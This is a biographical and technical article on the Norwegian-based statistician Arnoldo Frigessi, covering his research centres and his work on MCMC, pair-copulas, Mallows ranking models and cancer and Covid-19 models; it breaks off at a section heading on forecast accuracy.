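# Arnoldo Frigessi: career, research and views on artificial intelligence

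## Career in Italy and Norway, and the first two research centres

Arnoldo Frigessi (born in Milan in 1959) is an Italian statistician who has worked in Norway since 1997. He is a professor at the University of Oslo and has directed four national research centres. In June 2025 he became head of the newest, TRUST, the Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI. Before that he was the founding director of Integreat, a centre for machine learning that combines data with existing knowledge. The statistician Ingrid Glad was its director by July 2026. Frigessi also advises the Norwegian Computing Center (Norsk Regnesentral, or NR), which he joined on arriving in Norway. His title there is scientific strategic advisor, according to NR's *Arnoldo Frigessi*.

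### From Milan to Oslo

Frigessi earned a *laurea*, an Italian degree comparable to a master's, in mathematics at the University of Milan. He gives the year as 1983 in an older CV and as 1984 in one from 2023. From 1986 to 1992 he did research at the Istituto per le Applicazioni del Calcolo, an institute for applied mathematics in Rome. He was then an associate professor in Venice (1992–1994) and at Rome's third university (1994–1997). The dates of these posts come only from his own *Curriculum vitae* from the mid-2010s. The University of Oslo confirms the posts in Rome and Venice in a short biography but gives no years.

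Many of his papers from the Italian period are about restoring noisy images, classifying satellite photographs, and how quickly random simulations converge. In 1992 and 1993, before he moved to Norway, he informally co-supervised Håvard Rue's thesis on image analysis in Trondheim. Rue later became a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and its contact person in the first of Frigessi's centres.

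He joined NR as a senior researcher in 1997 and became a chief research scientist in 1999. NR is an independent research foundation for applied statistics, machine learning and computer science that earns most of its income from contracts. At the start of 2024 it had 93 employees on the University of Oslo's campus, 81 of them researchers. Norwegian companies paid for 44% of its projects in 2023, according to Norsk Regnesentral's *Årsrapport 2023* (2024). The Research Council of Norway, the state body that also funds the four centres, paid for another 31%, and the rest of the money came from the public sector and from abroad. Frigessi's main project in the early years, "Knowledge, Data, and Decisions" (1998–2002), received 1.7 million euros from the Research Council and involved about 30 statisticians.

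From 2000 he spent a fifth of his time as an adjunct professor in the university's mathematics department. In 2003 he took a chair in statistics at the Department of Biostatistics, on the university's medical side, and kept a part-time post at NR. From 2014 to 2023 he also directed the Oslo Centre for Biostatistics and Epidemiology, which the University of Oslo describes as a joint centre of its own biostatistics department and the corresponding department at Oslo University Hospital. Manuela Zucknick has been the centre's director since September 2023, according to her University of Oslo profile.

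Much of Frigessi's research uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution over whatever is unknown, called the prior, and uses data to update it to a new distribution, called the posterior. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Suppose geologists give a site a 20% chance of holding oil, and a certain seismic echo appears at 80% of sites with oil and 30% of sites without. If the echo appears, the two products are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for oil and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for no oil, so the chance of oil rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24), or 40%. Machine learning usually starts from examples. An algorithm with many adjustable numbers makes predictions, a loss function measures how wrong they are, and the algorithm changes the numbers step by step to reduce the loss. Nobody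 programs the rules explicitly, which is also part of the definition in Norsk Regnesentral's *Machine learning*. A bank might train such an algorithm on past mortgages to predict which borrowers will default. The two approaches overlap, because a statistician can give the adjustable numbers a prior and use the data to find their posterior. The predictions then come with a measure of uncertainty, but they usually require much more computing.

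### Two types of centre

Statistics for Innovation and BigInsight, the two centres described below, were centres for research-based innovation, known by the Norwegian abbreviation SFI. Integreat is a Centre of Excellence, or SFF. An SFI runs for about eight years, and its researchers work with companies and public bodies, which pay part of the cost. An SFF does basic research for up to ten years. The first SFFs opened in 2002 and the first SFIs in 2007. The English names are easy to confuse because both Frigessi and NR have called an SFI a "centre of excellence for research-based innovation". Frigessi's list of past grants also includes one for a biostatistics centre at the University of Oslo that had been a finalist in an earlier SFF competition.

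In its *Evaluation of the Scheme for Research-based Innovation (SFI)* (2018), the outside evaluator DAMVAD counted more than 500 partners in 38 centres between 2007 and 2016. It found that the scheme worked well in bringing companies and strong research groups together, and that the research was generally of high quality. The main sources on how individual partners benefited from Frigessi's two centres are the final reports written by the centres themselves, which had a clear incentive to emphasise their successes.

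### Statistics for Innovation, 2007–2014

Frigessi directed Statistics for Innovation for all eight years of its existence. NR hosted the centre, the University of Oslo and NTNU were research partners, and eleven companies and public institutions took part. According to Norsk Regnesentral's *(sfi)2 Statistics for Innovation Final Report*, the annual budget was about 40 million kroner (4.5 million euros), including contributions in kind, and more than 100 scientists and professionals participated. The English name and the Norwegian centre type both shorten to "sfi". The "2" is an exponent, and Frigessi explained the square as a sign of the "non-linear return of the investment".

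The partners came from petroleum, finance, marine research and health. The centre brought them together on the grounds that they had similar statistical problems. All of them collected large amounts of data from different sources and found it hard to pick out the informative part. They had also already done the easy analyses, so any further advantage over competitors had to come from smaller effects that simple methods miss.

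| Partner | What it obtained |
|---|---|
| Statoil (oil) | A tool for choosing the order in which to drill exploration wells; PCube, software that computes the probabilities of different rock and fluid types from seismic data |
| DNB (banking) | Pair-copula models of how financial risks depend on one another; a way to repair invalid correlation matrices |
| Gjensidige (insurance) | Car-claim models that allow for differences between individual policyholders; maps of future weather damage to buildings |
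| Norsk Hydro (energy and metals) | Forecasts of electricity prices and of wind and solar production |
| Institute of Marine Research | Estimates of the number of fish caught in each age group; seasonal maps of young fish in the Barents Sea |
| Oslo University Hospital | A web-based system for analysing genomic data; a patented gene-expression test for breast cancer |
| PubGene (bioinformatics) | Text-mining tools for medical literature |
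| Smerud (medical research) | A joint analysis of clinical trials of anti-TNF drugs, used against autoimmune diseases |

The correlation problem at DNB arises when analysts test how the bank would fare in a crisis. They work with a correlation matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of assets moves together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The analysts may change some of the entries by hand, and the resulting matrix can be impossible. For example, if assets A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and B and C do too, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. If an analyst enters zero for A and C, some portfolio of the three will have a negative variance, which makes no sense as a measure of risk. The centre's tool finds the valid matrix closest to the one the analyst wanted.

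Fisheries authorities could use the maps of young fish to decide which areas to close to shrimp fishing. They close an area temporarily when it has too many juvenile fish, which they have to judge from a limited number of samples. The centre reported that its method gave much better estimates from the same sampling effort, or the same precision from far fewer samples.

The breast cancer test was meant to help doctors decide whether a patient should have radiotherapy after a mastectomy. Other tests on the market gave a prognosis, and the centre described its own as the first to indicate how a patient would respond to radiotherapy. A patent is evidence that an invention is new, but not that it helps patients, so the evidence that the test is useful is weaker than for PCube, which Statoil used and which reached the market in several versions.

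Lars Holden, then NR's managing director, said the partners' long-term commitment had allowed the work to continue through the financial crisis of 2009–2010 without any cut in activity.

### BigInsight, 2015–2024

BigInsight opened in April 2015, a few months after Statistics for Innovation closed, with NR again as host and Frigessi as director. DNB, Gjensidige, Norsk Hydro and Oslo University Hospital continued from the first centre. New members included the engineering company ABB, the ship classification company DNV, the telecommunications company Telenor, the tax administration, the labour and welfare administration (NAV) and the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. With Statistics Norway, which joined in 2018, the consortium had fifteen members. BigInsight was still NR's largest project in 2023.

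BigInsight has since called itself the first AI centre in Norway, though it acknowledges in the summary of its final report that "We did not call it AI at the time". The original plan referred to model-based statistics and machine learning, and named two challenges: fitting solutions to the individual, such as a patient or a bank customer, and predicting short-lived events.

By the end, BigInsight had published more than 200 scientific papers. Explainable AI, the study of why an algorithm made a particular prediction, was not in the original plan, but the centre took it up and became known for it. A well-known tool in this field is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It can be used, for example, to explain a model that predicts whether a borrower will default from their age, income and years in work. The method reveals these features to the model one at a time, records how much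 each changes the expected prediction, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. The averages add up to the difference between this borrower's prediction and the mean prediction, so each one measures how much its feature contributed to that difference.

The difficulty is in filling in the features not yet revealed. A common shortcut treats them as unrelated to the known ones, and may end up testing the model on a 22-year-old with thirty years in work. BigInsight researchers developed approximations that account for the dependence between features, in a 2021 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. It was one of four papers that the centre selected for a celebration in November 2023. Another, from 2022, was about monitoring equipment with many sensors at once. Sensors on the same machine tend to rise and fall together, and a method that accounts for this can separate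 a real fault from ordinary variation better than one that treats each sensor alone. The centre applied such methods to ships. The other two papers were about mortgage defaults and the simulation of breast cancer treatment.

BigInsight considers its modelling of the Covid-19 epidemic in Norway its greatest achievement. It also says it was the first in the country to ask the data protection authority for permission to do machine learning research on personal data. Its final report notes, in a slightly surprised tone, that many partners particularly liked the informal contact between companies and public agencies at weekly lunches and annual meetings.

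Twenty-six doctoral students supported by BigInsight had defended their theses by February 2025. By then, more than 45 master's students had also written theses at the centre, and over 30 postdoctoral researchers had worked there. The centre also contributed to a new master's programme in data science at the University of Oslo.

The sources disagree on how long Frigessi ran BigInsight. His 2023 CV lists him as director until 2024, the centre's last year, but Anders Løland, a research director at NR, had replaced him by mid-November 2023, probably not long before. BigInsight's account of the celebration on 17 November 2023 named Løland as director and described Frigessi as director "until recently", now at Integreat (BigInsight, 2023). Løland had been a co-director since November 2017, when Frigessi announced the appointment on BigInsight's website (2017). Frigessi stayed on as a co-director,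 the role he has on BigInsight's *People* page, and he and Løland wrote the *BigInsight Final Report*. The 2024 in his CV may be the year the centre was planned to end.

### Students and honours

Frigessi has supervised 49 doctoral students, according to his 2023 CV. The older CV lists 27, starting with a student at Louvain in Belgium in 1991, and 22 of them had at least one other supervisor. Some of the students became colleagues. Ingrid Hobæk Haff, who wrote her thesis on pair-copula constructions, became a co-director of BigInsight at the same time as Løland, and Ida Scheel became one of its principal investigators. Frigessi has also supervised nine master's students at the University of Hawassa in Ethiopia, where he has worked on a Norwegian-funded programme in mathematical and statistical modelling.

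He was scientific secretary of the Bernoulli Society, an international association for probability and statistics, from 2004 to 2008, and chaired the programme committee of its 2012 world congress in Istanbul, held jointly with the Institute of Mathematical Statistics. According to his CV, he was elected to the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters and the Norwegian Academy of Technological Sciences in 2008. NR's annual report for 2023 also lists him as a member of both.

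In June 2021 he received the Sverdrup prize, the Norwegian Statistical Association's research prize, at a Nordic conference in Tromsø, according to a BigInsight announcement that day. *The Sverdrup Prize*, a page on the University of St Andrews' MacTutor history of mathematics site, lists him as the senior winner for that year. His own CV is the only source for an Italian knighthood, also from 2021.

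In June 2024, Frigessi received the lifetime achievement award of NORA, the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium. The committee cited his publications, his leadership of research centres and his supervision of more than 40 doctoral students, according to BigInsight's *Arnoldo Frigessi awarded NORA's Lifetime achievement Award*. In the University of Oslo's *Major tribute to Arnoldo Frigessi*, he said he was "surprised and delighted" because he took the award as a sign that Norwegian AI researchers recognised how much their field needs statistics and probability theory.

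## Three statistical methods: simulation, dependence and rankings

### How fast random simulations converge

In Italy, Frigessi worked on restoring noisy images. The Bayesian approach gives every possible picture a posterior probability, but there are 2^10,000 possible black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, too many for any computer to go through. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws a sample instead. It starts from any picture and makes many small random changes, following rules which ensure that in the long run it visits each picture in proportion to its posterior probability. The early pictures still depend on the starting point, so it matters how quickly this dependence fades.

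In 1993, Frigessi, Patrizia di Stefano, Chii-Ruey Hwang and Shuenn-Jyi Sheu studied this question in a *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* paper about algorithms that change one pixel at a time.

The Gibbs sampler picks a pixel and computes the probability that it is black, given the current colours of all the others. It then makes the pixel black with that probability and white otherwise, whatever its old colour was. The Metropolis algorithm picks a pixel and proposes switching its colour. It divides the probability of the picture with the switch by the probability of the picture without it. If the ratio is 1 or more, it makes the switch. If the ratio is, say, 0.3, it makes the switch with probability 0.3. Both algorithms then repeat the process with another pixel. They use only ratios of probabilities, so the unknown constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels out.

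Either algorithm has a transition matrix, a table with a row and a column for every possible picture. Each entry is the probability of going from the row's picture to the column's picture in one step. If the algorithm picks its pixels at random, the gap between the chain's current distribution and the target is a sum of patterns, and each step multiplies every pattern by a fixed number, its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to the target, which a step leaves unchanged. The others normally lie strictly between −1 and 1, so their patterns shrink with each step, and the pattern whose eigenvalue is furthest from zero shrinks most slowly. After n steps the error is roughly proportional to |λ|ⁿ, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The error falls below 1% of its initial size in seven steps if |λ| is 0.5, and in about 460 if it is 0.99.

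With two colours, the Gibbs sampler is faster on this measure when neighbouring pixels influence each other weakly, and Metropolis is faster when the influence is strong. The difference already appears in a picture of two pixels. If each of the two colourings with matching pixels is w times as probable as each of the two with different pixels, then |λ| is w/(1 + w) for the Gibbs sampler and the larger of 1/w and 1 − 1/w for Metropolis.

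| How much more probable a matching picture is | Gibbs sampler: \|λ\| | Steps to 1% error | Metropolis: \|λ\| | Steps to 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.56 | 8 | 0.80 | 21 |
| 4 times | 0.80 | 21 | 0.75 | 17 |

Metropolis converges faster than the Gibbs sampler once w exceeds 1.62. It is more likely to change the picture. If a switch would halve the picture's probability, Metropolis makes it half the time and the Gibbs sampler a third of the time. This helps when the influence is strong, because a chain can then get stuck in an all-black or all-white picture. When the influence is weak, Metropolis switches at almost every step and alternates between matching and different colours. Its eigenvalue is then negative, and the chain's distribution moves back and forth around the target. At w = 1 it never settles. The Gibbs sampler has no negative eigenvalues if it picks its pixels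 at random.

The advantage of Metropolis over the Gibbs sampler shrinks as the influence grows. In *On the Rate of Convergence of the Metropolis Algorithm and Gibbs Sampler*, Ingrassia (1994) proved that the two converge at the same rate at low temperature, the physicists' term for strong influence. Ingrassia also gave two examples of Metropolis in which the smallest eigenvalue determines the speed of convergence, so looking only at the positive eigenvalues can give the wrong speed.

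Both algorithms were extremely popular in statistics by the time Roberts and Rosenthal (1998) reviewed the theory. The eigenvalue is more useful for choosing between algorithms than for deciding when to stop one, because the matrix for a realistic picture is far too large to write down. For continuous quantities, the error may not even shrink by a fixed factor at each step. Mengersen and Tweedie (1996), in *Rates of convergence of the Hastings and Metropolis algorithms*, worked out when it does. For example, if the algorithm proposes new values without regard to the current one, the proposal density must be at least some fixed fraction of the target density essentially everywhere.

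### Pair-copulas

A bank with several kinds of assets needs to know how each behaves alone and how likely they are to fall together. Copulas separate the two questions. Let F(x) be the probability that a variable is no greater than x. On a day when a share has one of its worst 5% of returns, F(x) is at most 0.05. Replacing each value x with F(x) spreads any continuous variable evenly between 0 and 1. A copula is the joint distribution of several variables transformed in this way, and it fully describes how they depend on each other, separately from how each behaves alone. Its density c is 1 everywhere if the variables are independent. A density of 3 at some point means that combination of values is three times as common as it would be under independence.

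Statisticians had many copulas for two variables but few for larger numbers. Harry Joe, Tim Bedford and Roger Cooke had found a way to build large ones out of small ones, and Håvard Rue, whose thesis Frigessi had co-supervised, told Frigessi and his colleagues about Bedford and Cooke's work. They turned it into a practical method in *Pair-copula constructions of multiple dependence* (2009). The authors were Kjersti Aas of NR, Claudia Czado of the Technical University of Munich, Frigessi and Henrik Bakken, who had worked on the subject at NR for his diploma thesis. For three variables the joint density is

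f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(x₁) · f₂(x₂) · f₃(x₃) · c₁₂(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂)) · c₂₃(F₂(x₂), F₃(x₃)) · c₁₃|₂(F(x₁|x₂), F(x₃|x₂))

The first three factors are the densities of the separate variables. The copula density c₁₂ links variables 1 and 2, and its arguments are their transformed values. Likewise, c₂₃ links variables 2 and 3. The last factor covers any remaining dependence between variables 1 and 3 once variable 2 is known. Its first argument, F(x₁|x₂), is the probability that variable 1 is at most x₁ when variable 2 equals x₂. Suppose variable 1 is the daily return on a share and variable 2 is the daily return on the stock market. If the share falls by 3% on a day when the market falls by 5%, F₁(x₁) is low but F(x₁|x₂) may be high, because the share did well for such a day.

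Each of the three copulas can be of a different type, and the result is always a valid distribution. This is useful because it rules out impossible correlation matrices like those at DNB. If three variables are normally distributed and variable 2 has a correlation of 0.9 with both 1 and 3, the construction gives a correlation of 0.81 + 0.19ρ between 1 and 3, where ρ is the correlation that remains between them once variable 2 is known. Any ρ from −1 to 1 is allowed, so the lowest possible correlation between 1 and 3 is 0.62, the same limit the bank's analysts faced.

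More variables require more levels, and the number of possible arrangements, which statisticians call vines, grows from 3 for three variables to 24 for four and 480 for five. The method fits the copulas on the first level to the data, uses them to compute the conditional probabilities for the second level, and repeats this for each higher level. It then adjusts all the parameters together.

The 2006 working-paper version by Aas and colleagues tested this on daily returns from January 1999 to July 2003 for Norwegian stocks, international stocks, Norwegian bonds and international bonds. The usual model for such data was a four-variable Student's t copula. It has a separate correlation for each pair of assets, but only one parameter, the degrees of freedom, for how strongly all of them tend towards joint extremes. A lower value means a stronger tendency. When fitted to each pair separately,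 this parameter ranged from 4 for international stocks and international bonds to 33 for Norwegian stocks and international bonds, so a single value could hardly fit every pair well.

The pair-copula model had 12 parameters, compared with 7 in the standard model, and fitted better even after a penalty for the extra ones. Its score on Akaike's information criterion, where lower is better, was −665.08, against −632.18. The practical difference was in tail dependence, the probability that one asset has an extreme return given that the other does, in the limit of ever more extreme returns. For international stocks and bonds it was 0.029 in the pair-copula model and 0.001 in the standard one, so someone holding both would have underestimated the risk of a large loss with the standard model. Both figures are extrapolations from four and a half years of data, though, and the ratio of 29 between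 them is much less certain than the better overall fit. In a later comparison, Berg and Aas found that pair-copulas also worked well on data not used for fitting.

### The simplifying assumption

The formula is exact for every distribution only if c₁₃|₂ can change with the value of x₂. In practice, statisticians nearly always use the same copula for all values of x₂, which they call the simplifying assumption. For example, if variables 1 and 3 are two bank shares and variable 2 is the market, the market can still affect both shares, but any remaining dependence between them must be the same in a crash as on a quiet day.

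Frigessi defended the assumption in a 2010 paper with Ingrid Hobæk Haff and Aas. They found it to be a rather good approximation even when it was far from true. Others had doubts, and *About tests of the "simplifying" assumption for conditional copulas* (2016) described the debate as "still largely open". Nagler wrote in *Simplified vine copula models* (2024) that much of the argument took place out of public view, in peer review, where some reviewers dismissed criticisms as relying on unrealistic toy examples and others told researchers to give up on simplified models.

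The assumption holds exactly for the multivariate normal and Student's t distributions, but for few other standard models. The evidence from real data that Nagler reviewed is mixed. The dependence between twins' birth weights changes with the length of the pregnancy, and the dependence between male and female life expectancy changes with a country's GDP. But one test found no violation in three sets of financial data, the kind of data that Aas and colleagues had used. Researchers chose many of these examples to demonstrate methods for detecting violations, so we cannot judge from them how common violations are.

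A more serious criticism is that a fitted model can show dependence that doesn't exist. Nagler simulated 10,000 observations of four variables, two of which were independent once the other two were known. The dependence at the lower levels varied strongly, which violated the assumption. The fitted model then showed a strong positive link between the two independent variables, because the top copula had absorbed the errors made at the lower levels. Nagler therefore advises against interpreting the conditional copulas without evidence that the assumption holds. The model's joint probabilities in this example were wrong by up to about 0.06. In a theoretical worst case the error can exceed 0.125, and for a rare and costly event even an error of 0.03 could be catastrophic.

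The best argument for the assumption is that the alternatives need far more data. Halving the error of a flexible estimate for ten variables takes roughly 128 times as many observations without the assumption but eight times as many with it, and the factor of eight stays the same for any number of variables. More data does not, however, reduce the error that the assumption itself introduces.

Czado has since worked on a correction. In *Calibrating simplified vine copulas with a noise contrastive estimation approach*, Kraus, Huk and Czado (2026) simulate data from a fitted simplified model and train a neural network to distinguish them from the real data. If the network can tell them apart, the model must be wrong, and the network's odds give a correction for each observation. The correction greatly improved the model for one of their two real data sets and was not needed for the other. Simplified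 models were still commonly used without correction in 2026, for example in *Online Conditional Vine Copulas* (2026), which forecasts electricity demand, and in *Stepwise Variational Inference with Vine Copulas* (2026). Integreat plans to build prior knowledge into pair-copulas.

### The Mallows ranking model

Valeria Vitelli, Øystein Sørensen, Marta Crispino, Frigessi and Elja Arjas wrote *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, which first appeared in 2014 and came out in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2018. It describes how to use people's rankings of the same set of items, such as films, to estimate what they agree on and what each person would think of the items they have not ranked.

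The model, which Colin Mallows proposed in 1957, assumes a consensus ranking and treats individual rankings as less probable the further they are from it. The probability of a ranking is exp(−αd/n)/Z, where d is its distance from the consensus, n is the number of items and α measures how closely people agree. The normalising constant Z, the sum of exp(−αd/n) over all possible rankings, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

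Suppose the consensus on three items is A, B, C. The Kendall distance counts the pairs that a ranking puts in the opposite order. If exp(−α/n) is 1/2, each such pair halves the probability:

| Ranking | Kendall distance | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0.381 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 1/2 | 0.190 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1/2 | 0.190 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.095 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1/4 | 0.095 |
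| C, B, A | 3 | 1/8 | 0.048 |

The weights add up to 2.625, which is Z. Building the rankings one item at a time gives Z without listing them all. Starting with A, B can go after it, which reverses no pairs, or before it, which reverses one. C then adds zero, one or two reversed pairs, whichever order A and B are in. Z is therefore (1 + 1/2) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 2.625. For 20 items there are more than two quintillion rankings, but this method needs only 19 factors.

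Other distances have no such shortcut. The footrule distance adds up how many places each item has moved, and Spearman's distance adds up the squares of those numbers. Inserting an item shifts the ones below it, and how much each shift changes the distance depends on where the shifted item already was, so the sum does not split into factors. Computing Z for these distances is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for large numbers of items. Most earlier work had therefore used the Kendall distance, whether or not it suited the data.

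Relabelling the items leaves these distances unchanged, so Z depends only on α and the number of items, not on which ranking is the consensus. Vitelli and colleagues could therefore estimate it in advance for a range of values of α and look it up later. The estimate uses importance sampling. A computer draws rankings from a simpler distribution, which assigns one item's place at a time and favours places near the consensus. It then divides each ranking's weight by the probability of drawing it and averages the results. For 100 items, a million draws took 12 minutes on a 64-core cluster.

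MCMC then explores the possible consensus rankings. Each step moves a random item a few places, shifts the items in between, and accepts or rejects the result using a version of the Metropolis rule. Errors in Z matter little here because, for a given α, Z is the same for every consensus ranking and cancels out. They mainly affect inferences about α. In simulations with 20 items, 10,000 draws were enough to give the same results as the exact value of Z.

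People rarely rank everything, so the method treats the missing ranks as additional unknowns and samples them too. It can also sort people into groups with different tastes. For 5,000 people in Japan who had ranked ten kinds of sushi, the researchers settled on six groups. Fatty tuna came first in four of them and eighth in another. The method works less well when people contradict themselves. When 60 people compared pairs of beach photographs, nine gave circular answers, such as preferring one beach to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. The researchers dropped those answers.

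The test closest to a recommender system used film ratings from MovieLens. It covered the 200 most-rated films and 6,004 users, each of whom had rated about 30 of them. The authors hid one comparison between two films for every user and computed the probability the model assigned to the user's actual preference. The median was 0.82 with five groups of users and 0.80 with eleven, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They used the same comparisons to choose between five and eleven groups, so 0.82 slightly overstates the model's accuracy. Predicting which of two popular films a user prefers is also easier than finding one good film among thousands.

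The model's probabilities may be more useful than its hit rate. In a simulation with three groups, predictions with an estimated probability between 0.70 and 0.75 were right 73% of the time. A shop or streaming service could therefore hold back recommendations with low probabilities until it has more data, instead of annoying the customer.

Sørensen, Crispino, Qinghua Liu and Vitelli made the method available in BayesMallows, a package for the statistical language R. To make recommendations more varied, Frigessi, Ida Scheel and others later adapted the model to implicit preferences, which a company infers from behaviour such as clicks. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) is about updating the results as new rankings arrive, which a recommender system needs to do all the time.

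## Models of breast cancer treatment and of epidemics

A mechanistic model uses equations to follow a process step by step, such as a drug spreading through a tumour or a virus through a population. Pair-copulas and ranking models, by contrast, describe patterns in data without explaining what causes them. Researchers take the equations of a mechanistic model from existing science and estimate the unknown numbers in them from data. Such a model can work with fairly little data, and researchers can use it to simulate an untried treatment or lockdown. With enough adjustment, however, a model with the wrong equations may still fit past data and then predict badly.

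### A tumour under treatment

In 2019 Frigessi, Xiaoran Lai, Alvaro Köhn-Luque, the cancer geneticist Vessela Kristensen and others published a model of breast cancer treatment in the journal *Cancer Research*. It simulates a cross-section of a tumour during twelve weeks of treatment with three chemotherapy drugs and bevacizumab, a drug that restricts the growth of blood vessels.

The simulation includes the tumour's cells and the blood vessels between them. The vessels bring oxygen, which the cells need in order to divide. Cells that are short of oxygen release VEGF, a protein that makes new vessels grow. Chemotherapy arrives through the same vessels, seeps into the tissue and kills cells, mainly those that are dividing. Meanwhile, the body gradually clears the drugs from the blood. Bevacizumab blocks VEGF, and this can deprive the tumour of oxygen but can also keep the chemotherapy out,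 so the best dose is hard to predict.

The patients came from a phase II trial of bevacizumab and had HER2-negative tumours, which do not have an excess of the growth receptor HER2. According to *Improving neuroendocrine tumor treatments with mathematical modeling*, a review of cancer models, the researchers used tissue samples, MRI scans and three molecular measurements from each tumour. These were the status of p53 (a protein that stops damaged cells from dividing), the activity of the VEGF gene, and a score for how disturbed the cells' response to low oxygen was.

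The team reproduced the outcomes of four patients and then correctly predicted the outcome of a fifth. Two of the first four tumours had not responded to treatment, and the researchers used the model to look for better treatments. In the simulations, smaller and more frequent doses of chemotherapy worked better for a tumour whose cells divided slowly, and a lower dose of bevacizumab allowed more of the chemotherapy to reach a tumour with a poor blood supply.

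The review concludes that such modelling can facilitate precision medicine, but results from five patients cannot show that it helps anyone. Reproducing a known outcome is much easier than predicting one, because the researchers can adjust the model until it fits. Only one of the results was a real prediction, and a coin toss would get that right half the time. Even five correct predictions would not prove much, since a method that is right only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of getting all five right. No patient received the alternative treatments, so their benefit has only been simulated.

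Other researchers have tested a simulation of this kind more thoroughly. *Highly accurate response prediction in high-risk early breast cancer patients* describes a different model, which predicted with "remarkable accuracy" whether treatment before surgery would eliminate the tumour. The researchers had not used data from these patients, who all came from one institution, to build the model. This is better evidence of accuracy, though only a trial in which doctors act on the predictions could show that patients live longer or suffer fewer side effects. Accurately predicting the response to such treatment is still a significant challenge, according to *Virtual Biomarkers and Simplified Metrics in the Modeling of Breast Cancer*, which presents another model based on MRI scans.

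Kristensen and Frigessi also coordinate RESCUER, an EU project on why breast cancers resist combinations of drugs.

### Influenza and mobile phones in Bangladesh

Frigessi began working on epidemics before Covid-19. One question in this work was how much detail about people's movements a model needs. Phone companies can record their customers' daily locations, but such data are sensitive and hard for researchers to obtain. An average over several months reveals much less about anyone's movements.

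*Time-aggregated mobile phone mobility data are sufficient for modelling influenza spread* (Engebretsen, Engø-Monsen and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in Bangladesh. Solveig Engebretsen worked at NR and the University of Oslo, and the last author was Birgitte Freiesleben de Blasio of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. The phone data covered 60 million customers, about 37% of the population, from April to September 2017. For each pair of the country's 544 subdistricts, the researchers counted how many people moved from one to the other each day.

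They had to estimate two unknown numbers: how easily the virus spread, and what share of cases appeared in the records of 12 hospitals. The probability of the hospital data under the model was too complicated to calculate, because an enormous number of epidemics could have produced the same data. They used approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which only requires simulating epidemics, and this is easy. A computer drew values for the two numbers from the prior, simulated an epidemic with them, and compared its length, total size, peak and overall curve with the data. It kept the values if the match was close enough and discarded them otherwise. After many repetitions, the values it had kept approximated the posterior.

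In 2017, each infected person infected an estimated 1.22 others on average, with a 95% interval from 1.20 to 1.24. The hospitals recorded an estimated 4 or so in every 100,000 cases, but this figure was much less precise, with plausible values from 0.5 to 8.

The researchers then simulated epidemics starting in five parts of the country. For four of the starting points, the virus reached the seven divisions in the same order with the six-month average as with the daily data. For the fifth, Dhaka, only the last two divisions changed places. The gravity model, the usual substitute for phone data, did worse. It assumes that travel between two places increases with their populations and decreases with distance, and it gave almost the same order wherever the epidemic began.

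The comparison shows that the average can replace daily data in this model, but it does not show that either gives the true path of an epidemic. The average probably worked because travel was regular. About 28% of people moved between subdistricts on a typical day, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points. A lockdown would have changed this pattern abruptly.

### The Norwegian Covid-19 model

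For Covid-19, the team therefore used phone data in real time. *A real-time regional model for COVID-19* (Engebretsen, Palomares and colleagues, 2023) describes the model that the Norwegian health authorities used during the first two years of the pandemic. De Blasio and Frigessi were again co-authors.

The model divides the people in each county into six groups, or compartments: susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious before symptoms, infectious with symptoms, infectious without ever having symptoms, and recovered. Every six hours, random draws determine how many people move from one group to the next. The chance that a susceptible person becomes infected depends on the share of infectious people in the county and on a transmission rate, β.

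In the model, some people then travel between counties. The phone company Telenor, which had nearly half the Norwegian market, counted movements between the country's 356 municipalities and removed any count below 20 to protect privacy. The researchers combined the counts into movements between the 11 counties, because the computing time grows with the square of the number of regions. The program sends visitors home before it sends out residents, because otherwise the population would mix too thoroughly and the virus would spread too fast.

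The reproduction number R, the average number of people whom one case infects, follows from β and from what was known about the disease:

| Infectious stage | Share of cases | Average days | Relative infectiousness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before symptoms | 60% | 2 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| With symptoms | 60% | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Never any symptoms | 40% | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The products add up to 4.7, so R is 4.7 times β as long as nearly everyone is susceptible. These assumptions came from the medical literature and imply that people who did not yet have symptoms caused about a third of infections. The researchers estimated β from daily hospital admissions and positive tests. They let it change on dates they chose themselves, such as when the government introduced or lifted restrictions.

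With a separate β for each county, the team had 94 of these rates to estimate by April 2021, compared with two unknown numbers for Bangladesh. Random draws from the prior would almost never match the data in every county, so the team used ABC in rounds. In the first round, it accepted fairly poor matches. In each later round, it slightly changed the values accepted in the previous one and applied a stricter limit on the mismatch. Oslo and neighbouring Viken had so many cases that they would have dominated the comparison, so the researchers gave them separate limits.

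Even this was too slow for weekly use, so Engebretsen and colleagues split the epidemic into periods. Once the computer had 1,000 good simulations of the first period, it continued from those and spent its time on the most recent reproduction numbers. This loses some of the connection between past and present values, and the researchers had not yet studied the method's convergence in theory.

Nationally, R fell from 3.24 before the lockdown of March 2020 to 0.49 after it, a reduction of 85% (95% interval 78–89%). Engebretsen and colleagues concluded that the effect was stronger in the most populated counties, but their estimates support this only weakly. The reduction was 93% in Viken and 89% in Oslo, but it was also 92% in Troms og Finnmark, which had about a third of Oslo's population. The estimate for Møre og Romsdal was 69%, with an interval from −2% to 85%. The model could not separate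 the effects of different restrictions because many began at the same time.

### How good were the forecasts?

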